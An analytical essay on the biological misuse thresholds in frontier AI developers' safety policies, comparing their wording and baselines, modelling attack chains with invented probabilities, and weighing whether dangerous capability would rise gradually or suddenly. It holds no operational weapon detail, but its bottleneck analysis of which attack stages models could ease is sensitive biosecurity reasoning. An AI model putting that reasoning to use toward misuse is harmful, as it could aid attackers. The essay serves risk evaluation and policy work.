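# Biological misuse thresholds for AI models, and why it is hard to say whether the next model will cross one

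## Biological thresholds and the question of the next model

A biological capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer must apply stronger safeguards to a model, because a model at that level could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have all published such thresholds for their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The thresholds are part of longer safety policies that also cover other dangers, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic has called it striking that every one of these policies includes biology, since frontier models are generalists and mostly not specially designed for biological work.

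Crossing a threshold has practical consequences, so somebody has to decide whether each new model has crossed one. OpenAI promised in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) to hold back any model that reaches its "High" level until the company is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs the lower of its two biological thresholds with filters that screen conversations, access controls for trusted users and protection against theft of the model's files.

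*Uplift*, a key term in these policies, is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Those other tools, such as an internet search or the chatbots of a few years ago, are the *baseline*. Uplift depends on the baseline, so the same model can give a lot of uplift to someone who had only a library and almost none to someone who already had last year's best model.

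The word *novice* is slightly misleading, because the developers mean someone with some technical training. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the similar example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. In most of these policies, an *expert* has doctoral-level training in a relevant field. The lower threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-1 (for chemical and biological) and OpenAI calls High, concerns serious help towards known weapons for people with basic training. The upper threshold, which they call CB-2 and Critical respectively, concerns serious help towards novel weapons, chiefly for experts.

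### Where the question came from

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the United States Senate that the models of the time could fill in only some of the steps towards a biological weapon, but might fill in many more within two to three years. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, describes the company's own red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Over six months, Anthropic and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours red-teaming its model through a secure interface without the monitoring that ran on the public version.

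They first specified what would count as dangerous: which information, in what combination, and with what accuracy and frequency. Accuracy and frequency matter because causing harm usually requires combining many correct pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is of little use. The experts found that the model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas but often in some. Larger models seemed to do this better.

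From this, Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with internet access alone, and do things they otherwise could not. It thought both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected real risk in two to three years rather than five or more.

This evidence was suggestive but hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, and its account doesn't compare people who had the model with people who didn't. The company seems to have recognized this gap, since one of the experiments it most wanted to run, and to repeat on later models, would measure how much faster a model makes this work than a search engine does. Others were already testing models too. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum that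 December that his biosecurity firm had been red-teaming models and running controlled experiments with their developers since February.

The forecast window ran from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and developers began to act at about the start of it. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. A month later, OpenAI said that it expected upcoming models to reach High, though its o3 model was still below that level. These steps are not enough to confirm the forecast, because taking precautions shows only that a developer could not rule out the ability, which is weaker evidence than finding it.

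### The question, stated exactly

Whether this model or the next one meets the description in the developer's threshold depends on where the threshold lies, how capable the current model is, and how much more capable the next one will be. An estimate of any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Some simple algebra helps to keep them apart. Suppose that one could read biological ability off a single scale from 0 to 100. Write T for the threshold, C for the current model's level and D for the gain that the next model brings. The next model crosses if

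C + D ≥ T.

Suppose a careful evaluator can say only that T lies between 60 and 80, C between 45 and 65, and D between 5 and 20. Then C + D lies between 50 and 85, so the next model could fall well short of the threshold or clearly cross it. (The numbers are invented, and no such scale exists. The 2023 testers had already found a model that was strong in some areas of biology and weak in others.) Better tests of today's model would narrow the range for C, but they would help only indirectly with D and would not narrow T, whose range is wide because of how the developers worded the threshold. More testing can therefore leave the question open.

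### What the developers wrote

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's text, from July 2026, defines the lower threshold, for "non-novel" weapons, as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and to deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic (2026) revised the upper threshold, for "novel" weapons, in May to fit its threat model better. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use the model to do work, from design to deployment, for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote sets the scale of harm at COVID-19 or worse.

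OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three areas of capability, one of which is biological and chemical. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the large developers belong, reproduced the wording of OpenAI's thresholds and those of five other members, as of May 2025, in an appendix to its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control's list. A model is also Critical if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel threat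 without human involvement.

Google DeepMind has a single threshold in this area, "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes it from version 3.0 of the company's framework, dated September 2025. A model reaches the level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps actors with few or moderate resources enough to raise the harm one would expect "at severe scale". The paper's comparison dates from July 2026 but still uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

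The table sets the five side by side. The OpenAI rows follow the text that the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, and the DeepMind row follows Anterola and colleagues.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Known threats, no scale stated |
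| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | None in the quoted wording | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | None stated | Highly dangerous novel threat, or full synthesis of a regulated or novel one |

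Anterola and colleagues read the lower thresholds as three versions of one idea, though they add that the agreement is only textual. Some of the differences are larger than they look, and two companies could agree on every fact about a model yet label it differently. DeepMind's actor has limited resources, while the other two companies' actors have limited training, so a poor but highly skilled virologist would fit only DeepMind's description at this level. OpenAI's novice would not count as a novice at Microsoft. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected, Microsoft classes someone with a general science education as "medium-skilled" and rates serious help to that person towards a known weapon as High. It rates help to a low-skilled person as Critical, its top level.

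The thresholds also differ in how much of the work they cover. CB-1 covers both making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, while OpenAI's High threshold ends at creation. A model that helped novices produce a weapon but gave no help with later steps could reach High and still fall below CB-1.

All three lower thresholds define the scale of harm less clearly than the actor. CB-1 uses the word "catastrophic", and elsewhere in the same policy Anthropic explains "catastrophic risk" with examples such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. If that meaning applies to CB-1, the threshold covers a small class of weapons; otherwise, it could include attacks with far fewer victims. OpenAI's definition of High gives no scale, although OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High as a level that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and associates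 Critical with "unprecedented new pathways".

The companies have much less in common at the upper level. CB-2 is about a funded team that lacks a specialist. One half of Critical is about a single expert. The other half is about full automation, and a model with good control of laboratory robots might meet it without giving uplift to any person. That half also covers regulated agents that already exist, so Critical isn't purely a threshold for novel weapons. DeepMind has published no upper level to compare. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI has not yet turned Critical into a concrete test in its published evaluations.

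### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline probably affects where a threshold falls more than any other part of its wording, and the developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI uses 2021, before capable chatbots were in general use. Anthropic's CB-2 uses the best AI models of 2023, so the comparison already includes some help from AI. CB-1 has no baseline, although its predecessor, CBRN-3, did. As the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, CBRN-3 compared full access to a model with the online resources of 2023, for an attacker with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start. The 2026 text omits all of those details. Amazon's baseline is whatever research and tools are publicly available now, so it changes over time.

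A moving baseline has an awkward property for anyone worried about the next model. Take a developer that would call uplift significant at 1.5 times the baseline, and suppose that each new model makes people 15% better at some relevant task than the model before it. If the previous model has always become part of the baseline by the time the next one arrives, then every release shows uplift of 1.15 and none ever crosses. Against the starting point, though, the gains compound:

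- after two releases, 1.15² ≈ 1.32
- after three, 1.15³ ≈ 1.52
- after five, 1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01

The third release crosses the threshold if the baseline is fixed. Without a fixed baseline, each model can look like a small step beyond what people already had, even as absolute ability climbs to a dangerous level. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the problem of shifting goalposts and gives it as the reason for choosing a baseline year.

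A fixed baseline year becomes less realistic over time, and the Forum itself worries that it may prove too inflexible as the wider risk changes. An attacker in 2026 has older AI models as well as the tools of 2021, and if an older model already gives most of the help, stronger safeguards on a new one prevent less than the measured uplift suggests. Uplift over the tools of 2021 is also hard to measure, because researchers need a comparison group that uses only those tools, and search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page. Researchers can block these answers, but participants who have used chatbots for years may still have knowledge and habits they picked up from them.

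Both kinds of baseline seem worth having, a fixed one for judging whether models have become dangerous and a moving one for judging whether releasing a particular model makes matters worse. It is a problem when a developer uses a moving baseline for the first question, because the answer will nearly always be no. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open problem, and CB-1 has no stated baseline, so whoever applies it has to choose one.

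### One result, several verdicts

A hypothetical trial shows how much the verdict can depend on a threshold's wording. Researchers ask people with science degrees to write a plan for a demanding but harmless laboratory task. One group has the tools of 2021, a second has everything available today, including older chatbots, and a third has the new model. Experts judge 20% of the steps workable in the first group's plans, 36% in the second's and 42% in the third's.

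The new model's score is more than double the score with 2021 tools (42 ÷ 20 = 2.1), which looks like meaningful counterfactual assistance under OpenAI's High threshold. It is only about 1.17 times the score with today's tools, so under a baseline like Amazon's it is hard to call the help material. Amazon's threshold also requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and a plan with more than half its steps wrong is not reliable. A similar objection applies to the High threshold, which requires assistance that *enables* novices to create a threat, and a score of 42% may not mean the model does that. The result settles very little for CB-1, because the evaluator would first have to pick a baseline and then find other evidence about deployment, which the trial did not measure.

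DeepMind's threshold needs a further step, because a score is not an expected harm. Anterola and colleagues use the standard formula

risk = N × P × H,

with N the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm from a success. Say there is one attempt a year, and the model raises P from 1 in 10,000 to 2.1 in 10,000. (That is generous, since a doubled score on a written plan need not double anyone's chance of success.) If a success would cause 100,000 casualties, expected casualties go from 10 a year to 21. If health services would contain the outbreak at 100, they go from 0.01 to 0.021. The uplift ratio is the same in both cases, and the added harm differs by a factor of a thousand. So a DeepMind evaluator has to hold a view on outbreaks and attackers, which an OpenAI evaluator applying High can mostly do without. Anterola and colleagues make the same point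 about the two companies' cyber thresholds, where one model can satisfy OpenAI's High before it triggers DeepMind's. For biology they gave N and H no values at all, because history offers almost no sophisticated modern attacks from which to estimate them.

Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small controlled study in which novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better on a weaponisation-related task than novices without a model. But even the best plan from a novice with the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. An evaluator's conclusion would therefore depend on whether they were looking for any help from the model or for enough help for a novice to succeed.

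In November 2025 Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below CBRN uplift level 1, while Anthropic and OpenAI were already treating their leading models as having reached the lower threshold. This difference may come from how the thresholds are worded, from real differences between the models, or from how cautious each developer chose to be. An outsider can't tell which from the published thresholds.

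### What "significantly" leaves open

Each of these thresholds depends on how an adjective or adverb is interpreted. The Frontier Model Forum found "significant", "meaningful" or "material" in all six of its members' frameworks, and accepted that developers must in practice use their own judgement about how much uplift is too much. The thresholds lack a number, but adding one would not be enough to remove the ambiguity.

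Someone also has to choose what to measure. Anthropic's 2023 conclusion did not separate speeding up a malicious user from enabling one to do what was previously impossible. A model that gets one person past a final obstacle may save hardly any time, yet matter far more than a model that halves the time of someone who would have succeeded anyway, because the second model creates no new attacker. Averages hide this kind of case. If a model turns exactly one of 50 novices in a trial from a complete failure into a complete success, the group's success rate rises by two percentage points, which most readers would call small, even though the fear behind the threshold is of a single success.

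Ratios also mislead because they leave out the starting probability. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance and doubling a one-in-ten chance are both "two times uplift", but only the second would alarm anyone. Nor does the word "uplift" specify how much time and money the user has, or how many failed attempts are allowed before the help stops counting. This is why losing the old CBRN-3 details matters.

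According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the document on a model's testing that accompanies its release) that it considered even the lower threshold too under-specified to judge with confidence whether a model passes it. OpenAI has conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Because of those assumptions, the answer would have been unclear even if the threshold had been well defined.

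The Frontier Model Forum considers more precise alternatives. A developer could set a quantitative limit on risk itself, such as a number of expected deaths per year, but nobody can yet estimate that reliably. It could also use the amount of computation that went into training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. Anterola and colleagues tried to set a quantitative limit for biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. Anthropic defends its loose wording by saying that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It admits that, as a result, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The defence is reasonable, but loose wording lets the developer, which has the most to lose if its model crosses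 a threshold, decide what counts as crossing it.

The industry agrees on less than its shared vocabulary suggests. The Frontier Model Forum drew its account from discussions among member firms and with specialists from universities and government. It describes an emerging consensus on one core threshold: whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum treats this threshold mainly as a trigger for closer assessment or further safeguards, reasoning that information alone may not get anyone into a laboratory or supply them with dangerous materials. A vague threshold can serve this fairly modest purpose tolerably well, since triggering too early leads to some extra testing and some unnecessary refusals.

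The Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift to low-skilled people. Several of its members also had thresholds for help to highly trained people, but these had no agreed form. The lack of agreement on this upper threshold has become the more pressing gap. Anterola and colleagues' table shows that by spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both treating their newest models as having reached the lower threshold and arguing that they were still below the upper one. For those two companies, the question is now mostly whether the next model will cross the upper threshold, which is CB-2 for Anthropic and Critical for OpenAI, the pair of definitions that overlap least.

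## Whether the danger would rise gradually or suddenly

A developer may get more or less warning before a model crosses a threshold, depending on how the danger grows. If each new model helps an attacker a little more than the one before it, developers can roughly predict the next model's effect from the last few releases. This is much harder if the help stays too weak to matter for years and then becomes enough within a single release, because the gain D in the inequality C + D ≥ T could be much larger than any gain so far. Both patterns are plausible in biology, mostly because an attack needs a long series of things to go right.

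### The attack chain as a product

An attack chain is the sequence of stages that must all succeed for an attack to happen. Anterola and colleagues write the chance of getting through the whole chain as a product,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing one stage, given that all the earlier ones succeeded. The stages don't have to be independent for this to hold. Somebody who has just managed one piece of difficult laboratory work is more likely to manage the next, and the conditional probabilities already take that into account. The values do differ between attackers, so a novice and a trained team each need their own set.

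What makes a stage hard may be information, hands-on skill or materials. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a novice has a 0.5 chance of working out what to do, a 0.02 chance of then having the skill to do it, and a 0.3 chance of getting the materials. The chance of success is

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.003,

or 3 in 1,000. Now give the novice a model that supplies perfect information. The first number rises to 1, but the product only doubles, to 0.006. If a later model also lifts the skill stage to 0.4, the product becomes 1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which is a further increase of 20 times.

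Hands-on skill is the *bottleneck stage* here, the one least likely to succeed. Raising a stage's probability from p to 1 multiplies the product by 1/p, so the most a novice can gain is a factor of 2 from information, about 3.3 from materials and 50 from skill. Help at other stages still counts. Going from 0.5 to 1 on information doubles the product, as does going from 0.02 to 0.04 on skill, but information can't rise any further. The gain from information also remains when skill improves later. If information had still been at 0.5 when skill rose to 0.4, the result would have been 0.06 instead of 0.12.

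Real models seem to be in roughly this position. Anterola and colleagues find that models score so high on tests of information that the tests no longer separate them, that scores on design and laboratory know-how are still rising, and that measured help across the whole chain is low and uncertain. They accept that very large gains in information may hardly change the chance of success while the physical stages stay hard. But they call this a "monitored, time-limited assumption", because automation and better design tools are already making those stages easier.

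Small gains at several stages can also add up to a large one. If a model makes each of the three stages above 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the product rises by a factor of 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, from 0.003 to about 0.010. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument about ESM3, a model for designing proteins. It cites a 2020 analysis by Sandberg and Nelson, who assumed that attackers and events follow a power law and showed that easing several steps at once raises the chance of success, in effect by shortening the chain. The paper says ESM3 could ease four of seven stages but calls this judgement subjective, and it is much weaker evidence than a measured change in p.

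### Why alternative routes weaken the reassurance

The simple product treats every stage as a single gate. Some stages have several, and an attacker needs only one of them. If the routes through a stage succeed independently with chances r₁, r₂ and so on, then the chance of getting through is

p = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

If a novice has three routes to materials, each with a 0.3 chance of success, p is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, and the novice's overall chance is 0.0066 instead of 0.003. An analyst who estimated only the most obvious route would underestimate that chance by more than a factor of two. Anterola and colleagues allow for multiple routes at two of the six stages in their chain, both mostly physical, and conclude that the single-gate product is a lower bound wherever a stage has more than one route.

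A way round the bottleneck stage itself would matter far more. If the novice's own skill stayed at 0.02 but some service or machine could do the work instead, with a 0.3 chance of success, the stage would rise to 1 − (0.98 × 0.7) ≈ 0.31 and the overall chance would go up nearly 16 times. These figures are too high if the routes tend to fail together, for example because the same check blocks all of them. Anterola and colleagues leave the number of real substitutes to expert judgement and say it probably differs between kinds of attacker.

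### How steady progress can look like a jump

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a stage. If a person gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time and can't go back to fix a mistake, they complete the task only 11% of the time. Getting each step right 95% of the time raises that to 60%.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
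| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An observer who counted only finished tasks would see almost nothing in the first three rows and then a takeoff. An observer with scores for each step would see steady improvement all the way down. (Real work allows second attempts, which changes the numbers a lot. At 80% a step with one retry, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 66%.)

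Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models' abilities really jump, and much of the argument is about this arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. In one, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

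Even people who know a model well can misjudge why it fails a test. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size, on a test of what words mean in context. Its developers suspected the way they had built and trained the model and suggested a different design. Google later got above chance with PaLM, a much larger model, without making those changes. GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

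Wei and colleagues acknowledged that a score that counts a long answer only when every part of it is right "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six of the tasks, they checked a finer measure, the model's error in predicting the correct answer, and found that it was already improving in small models whose task scores had not risen. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

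In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the objection into a theory in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model gets each token (a short chunk of text) right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p to the power L, as in the ten-step table. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a smooth curve. They also generated many more test questions and found that small models with apparent scores of zero were above chance.

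Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that scores on two large exam-style tests started to improve only once the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. This happened under two continuous measures as well as under plain accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the choice of metric does not explain the results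 on several tasks, including some types of arithmetic and translation. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), however, finds the evidence for all the usual claims incomplete, partly because those claims rest on the assumptions that simpler models really lack the ability and that larger ones haven't memorised the answers.

Newer research suggests that luck affects whether and when a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting points. On tasks such as adding long numbers, the models clustered into successes and failures, with few in between, even when scored on a continuous scale. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in small models for *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They examined copies saved throughout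 training from models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. This happened at a different time for each random start, and usually earlier in larger models.

The leap also coincided with the model learning particular attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted those patterns into the copy from just before the leap, they recovered most of the performance. This is good evidence that some abilities arrive abruptly, however they are scored. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks are trivial. Helping someone through laboratory work probably draws on many small skills, and if a model acquires these at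 random times, its overall ability could still rise fairly smoothly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the scoring point in a form that carries over to biology. Let Z be a continuous score and τ the level that counts as a pass. The reported ability is then

A = Pr(Z > τ),

which can change sharply even while Z shifts smoothly. For most uses of a language model the cut-off is the tester's choice, and a different choice makes the jump go away. An attack comes with a cut-off of its own, because somebody who completes nine stages out of ten has no weapon. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring about prediction, since good measurements of the steps would show the rise in advance, but not about how quickly the danger itself could grow.

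A trial with too few participants can miss a low success rate, just as a test with too few questions can. If a model gives novices a 1% chance of finishing some task, a trial with 50 of them will record no successes about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The success rate may therefore already be rising when a small trial records no successes.

### The case for a gradual rise

The best argument for gradual change is that biological work is physical. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests frontier models, contrasts biology with cybersecurity. A model can find a weakness in software, write the code to exploit it and act directly on the target. In biology, somebody still has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and work within the limits of a laboratory. SecureBio therefore expects a "spectrum of uplift", along which models help users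 with more and more of the work, rather than a single clear line between safe and dangerous models.

Differences between users also make a gradual rise more likely. Some beginners would fail at almost every stage and others are one obstacle short of success, so an improved model would enable only some of them to succeed. In the formula above, a wide spread in Z makes A rise slowly. The laboratory evidence so far doesn't contradict this. An essay in War on the Rocks by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering describes a trial in which chatbots made no real difference to beginners' overall success.

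SecureBio also has the longest set of measurements. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several biosecurity-relevant tests into one number, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale for comparing AI models. The tests range from troubleshooting laboratory problems to writing code to operate laboratory machines. SecureBio says the public dashboard that includes the index covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures. The scores rise clearly from one generation of models to the next.

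The index sometimes dips, mostly where a newer model refuses questions that an older one in the same family would have answered. SecureBio thinks the trend holds despite these dips, but they can be large. In one comparison, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of some question sets and scored better on the questions they did answer. A model that answers 40% of the questions and gets 60% of those right has a raw score of 24%. Scoring only the answered questions gives 60%, which is too generous if the model refused the hardest ones. A sudden rise or fall in the index may therefore reflect a developer's safeguards more than its model's knowledge.

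The index is good evidence that knowledge and planning ability have grown steadily, but much weaker evidence about the chain as a whole. The tests run on computers, so the results bear mainly on the information stages and hardly at all on a beginner's manual skill or supply of materials. Combining many tests into one number also smooths out a jump in any one of them. For both reasons, the steady rise on SecureBio's graph is compatible with a sudden crossing.

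The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, calls data a critical bottleneck for specialised biological models. Most large-scale data still come from ordinary scientific projects, whose organisers did not set out to collect the data that would most improve a model. If better biological models need new experiments, their progress depends partly on how fast laboratories can work. That is a reason to expect them to improve more slowly, though a single large data-collection effort could change this.

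### The case for a sudden one

The danger could rise suddenly even without a sudden gain in intelligence. This could happen if something made a bottleneck stage easier after the other stages had already become easy, as in the example where lifting the skill stage multiplied the total by 20.

One possible cause of a sudden rise is the combination of AI agents with biological design tools. An agent is a model that can plan, use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A biological design tool is a specialised program, often an AI model, that predicts or proposes structures or sequences, such as those of proteins or DNA. Using these tools usually takes expertise in both biology and computing, because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the inputs and interpret the results. An agent could do much of that for the user.

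The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents combined with biological tools may have capabilities that testers would miss if they evaluated each part alone. It says agents could lower the barriers for people without expertise and raise the maximum harm that experts could cause. These two effects correspond fairly well to the lower and upper thresholds. The Forum cites tests by RAND, a research organisation, in which agents could already do the first steps of selecting and operating such tools. It expects agents to coordinate many advanced tools across a whole project in the near future.

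Some evidence suggests that the combination of model and tool already works for benign research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that Claude autonomously designed new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) and that laboratory experiments confirmed them. This work is useful for drug discovery and is a long way from a weapon. Thresholds are harder to judge because a new tool can appear months after a developer has tested its model. What the two can do together may therefore increase without the release of a new frontier model.

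Laboratory automation is another possible cause of a sudden rise. Anterola and colleagues argue that it could turn some physical barriers into informational ones, where models are already strong. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks. On a task about operating a laboratory robot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on every run. Someone still has to own the robot, supply it and notice when something goes wrong.

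The danger probably won't rise immediately, though the timing is uncertain. The War on the Rocks essay describes cell culture as still poorly automated and expects automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s. Until then, it argues, releasing an AI-designed virus will require a trained technician. It also estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the relevant vocational skills, so the need for hands-on skill is an obstacle for most people but not for everyone.

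That matters a great deal for the upper threshold. The well-funded, PhD-level team in Anthropic's CB-2 definition lacks a world-leading specialist. Its invented numbers might be 0.05 for information, 0.6 for skill and 0.7 for materials, which multiply to 0.021. A model that raised the first number to 0.5 would raise the total tenfold, to 0.21, without touching any physical stage. The bottleneck argument is much less comforting here than it is for novices, because the scarce thing may be exactly what models are getting better at. (It may not be. A specialist's value could lie in years of practical experience that no model can pass on in text.)

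People who expect a sudden rise also point to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software weaknesses alarmed governments in spring 2026. Anterola and colleagues give results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed the whole attack in none of ten attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, from April, completed it in six.

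This apparent jump is also consistent with steady progress. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 60% success rate would need about 98.4% reliability at each step. At 93% a step, a model would complete the attack about 10% of the time, and would have about a one-in-three chance of failing ten attempts in a row. So a gain of five or six percentage points a step could produce the whole contrast. The calculation is crude, since real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry. Anterola and colleagues also report that success on this kind of test has tended to rise regularly with model capability.

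SecureBio thinks Mythos should have surprised people less than it did. Security experts had warned for years that models were passing the relevant milestones, although nobody could say when one would become dangerous. SecureBio expects biology to go the same way, but with less agreement on what would count as dangerous. The parallel is suggestive, though it's strongest for the stages of an attack that happen on a computer.

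### AI-designed phages

The most striking result in biological design so far is the use of AI to design working bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They generated thousands of candidate genomes, built and tested nearly 300, and got 16 working phages. They describe this as the first generative design of complete genomes. The Evo models had earlier produced working systems with only a few genetic components. The natural phage used as the template, by contrast, has 11 genes, in a genome so tightly organised that a single mutation can ruin it.

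Some of the new phages competed well with natural ones. A mixture of them also quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the template phage, which a comparable mixture of natural phages failed to do. This is promising for medicine because resistance is a central problem for phage treatments. It also shows that an AI model can propose whole genomes that work, in this case with a useful property that their closest natural relatives lacked.

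The result is limited evidence about weapons. King and colleagues started from one of the most studied viruses in biology, trained the models further on its relatives, and filtered the output by computer before building anything, so the success rate of about 5% applies only to selected candidates. According to the War on the Rocks essay, every design that worked was at least 92% identical to a known virus, the training data left out viruses that infect humans, and turning the designs into phages took a lot of skilled manual labour. A review on PREreview of the earlier preprint praised the laboratory work but criticized the lack of explicit baselines. Without them, it's hard to tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from a good template and careful engineering.

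The result is still a worrying sign of where things are going. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes the working designs as close to known viruses, but concludes that this limited novelty doesn't remove the safety concern. The War on the Rocks essay predicts that the success rate will rise, as it did for proteins designed to bind to a target, from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025.

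A gradual rise in the share of designs that work can also have an abrupt effect. If 1 in 1,000 designs works, a team that can test 100 has about a 10% chance of finding one that does. At 1 in 20, the chance is over 99%. For a small team, most of the practical difference comes long before half of all designs work. But this applies only to the design stage of an attack, and the phage experiment provides little evidence about later stages. We also can't tell from a single success rate whether the rise was gradual.

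### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about data that evaluators could collect.

| What evaluators measure | If the danger rises gradually | If it rises suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the hardest steps, with partial credit | Improves a little with each model | Stays flat, then climbs steeply |
| How far novices get in laboratory work | Somewhat further with each generation of models | They keep stopping at the same stage until one model gets many of them past it |
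| A model with design tools against the same model without | The gap widens slowly | A large gap opens when a new tool or agent arrives |
| Similar models from separate training runs | Similar abilities | Some have the ability and others lack it |
| Completion of whole tasks | Rare successes appear well before common ones | None, then many |

The last row is the most likely to make headlines but the least useful of the five. As the Mythos arithmetic shows, steady gains at each step can also take whole-task success from zero to common between two models, especially with only ten attempts. The first row distinguishes the views better. If scores at the hardest steps rise steadily, an evaluator can extend the trend and multiply the scores across steps. That isn't possible if scores stay flat and then jump, as they did in Baherwani and colleagues' small models.

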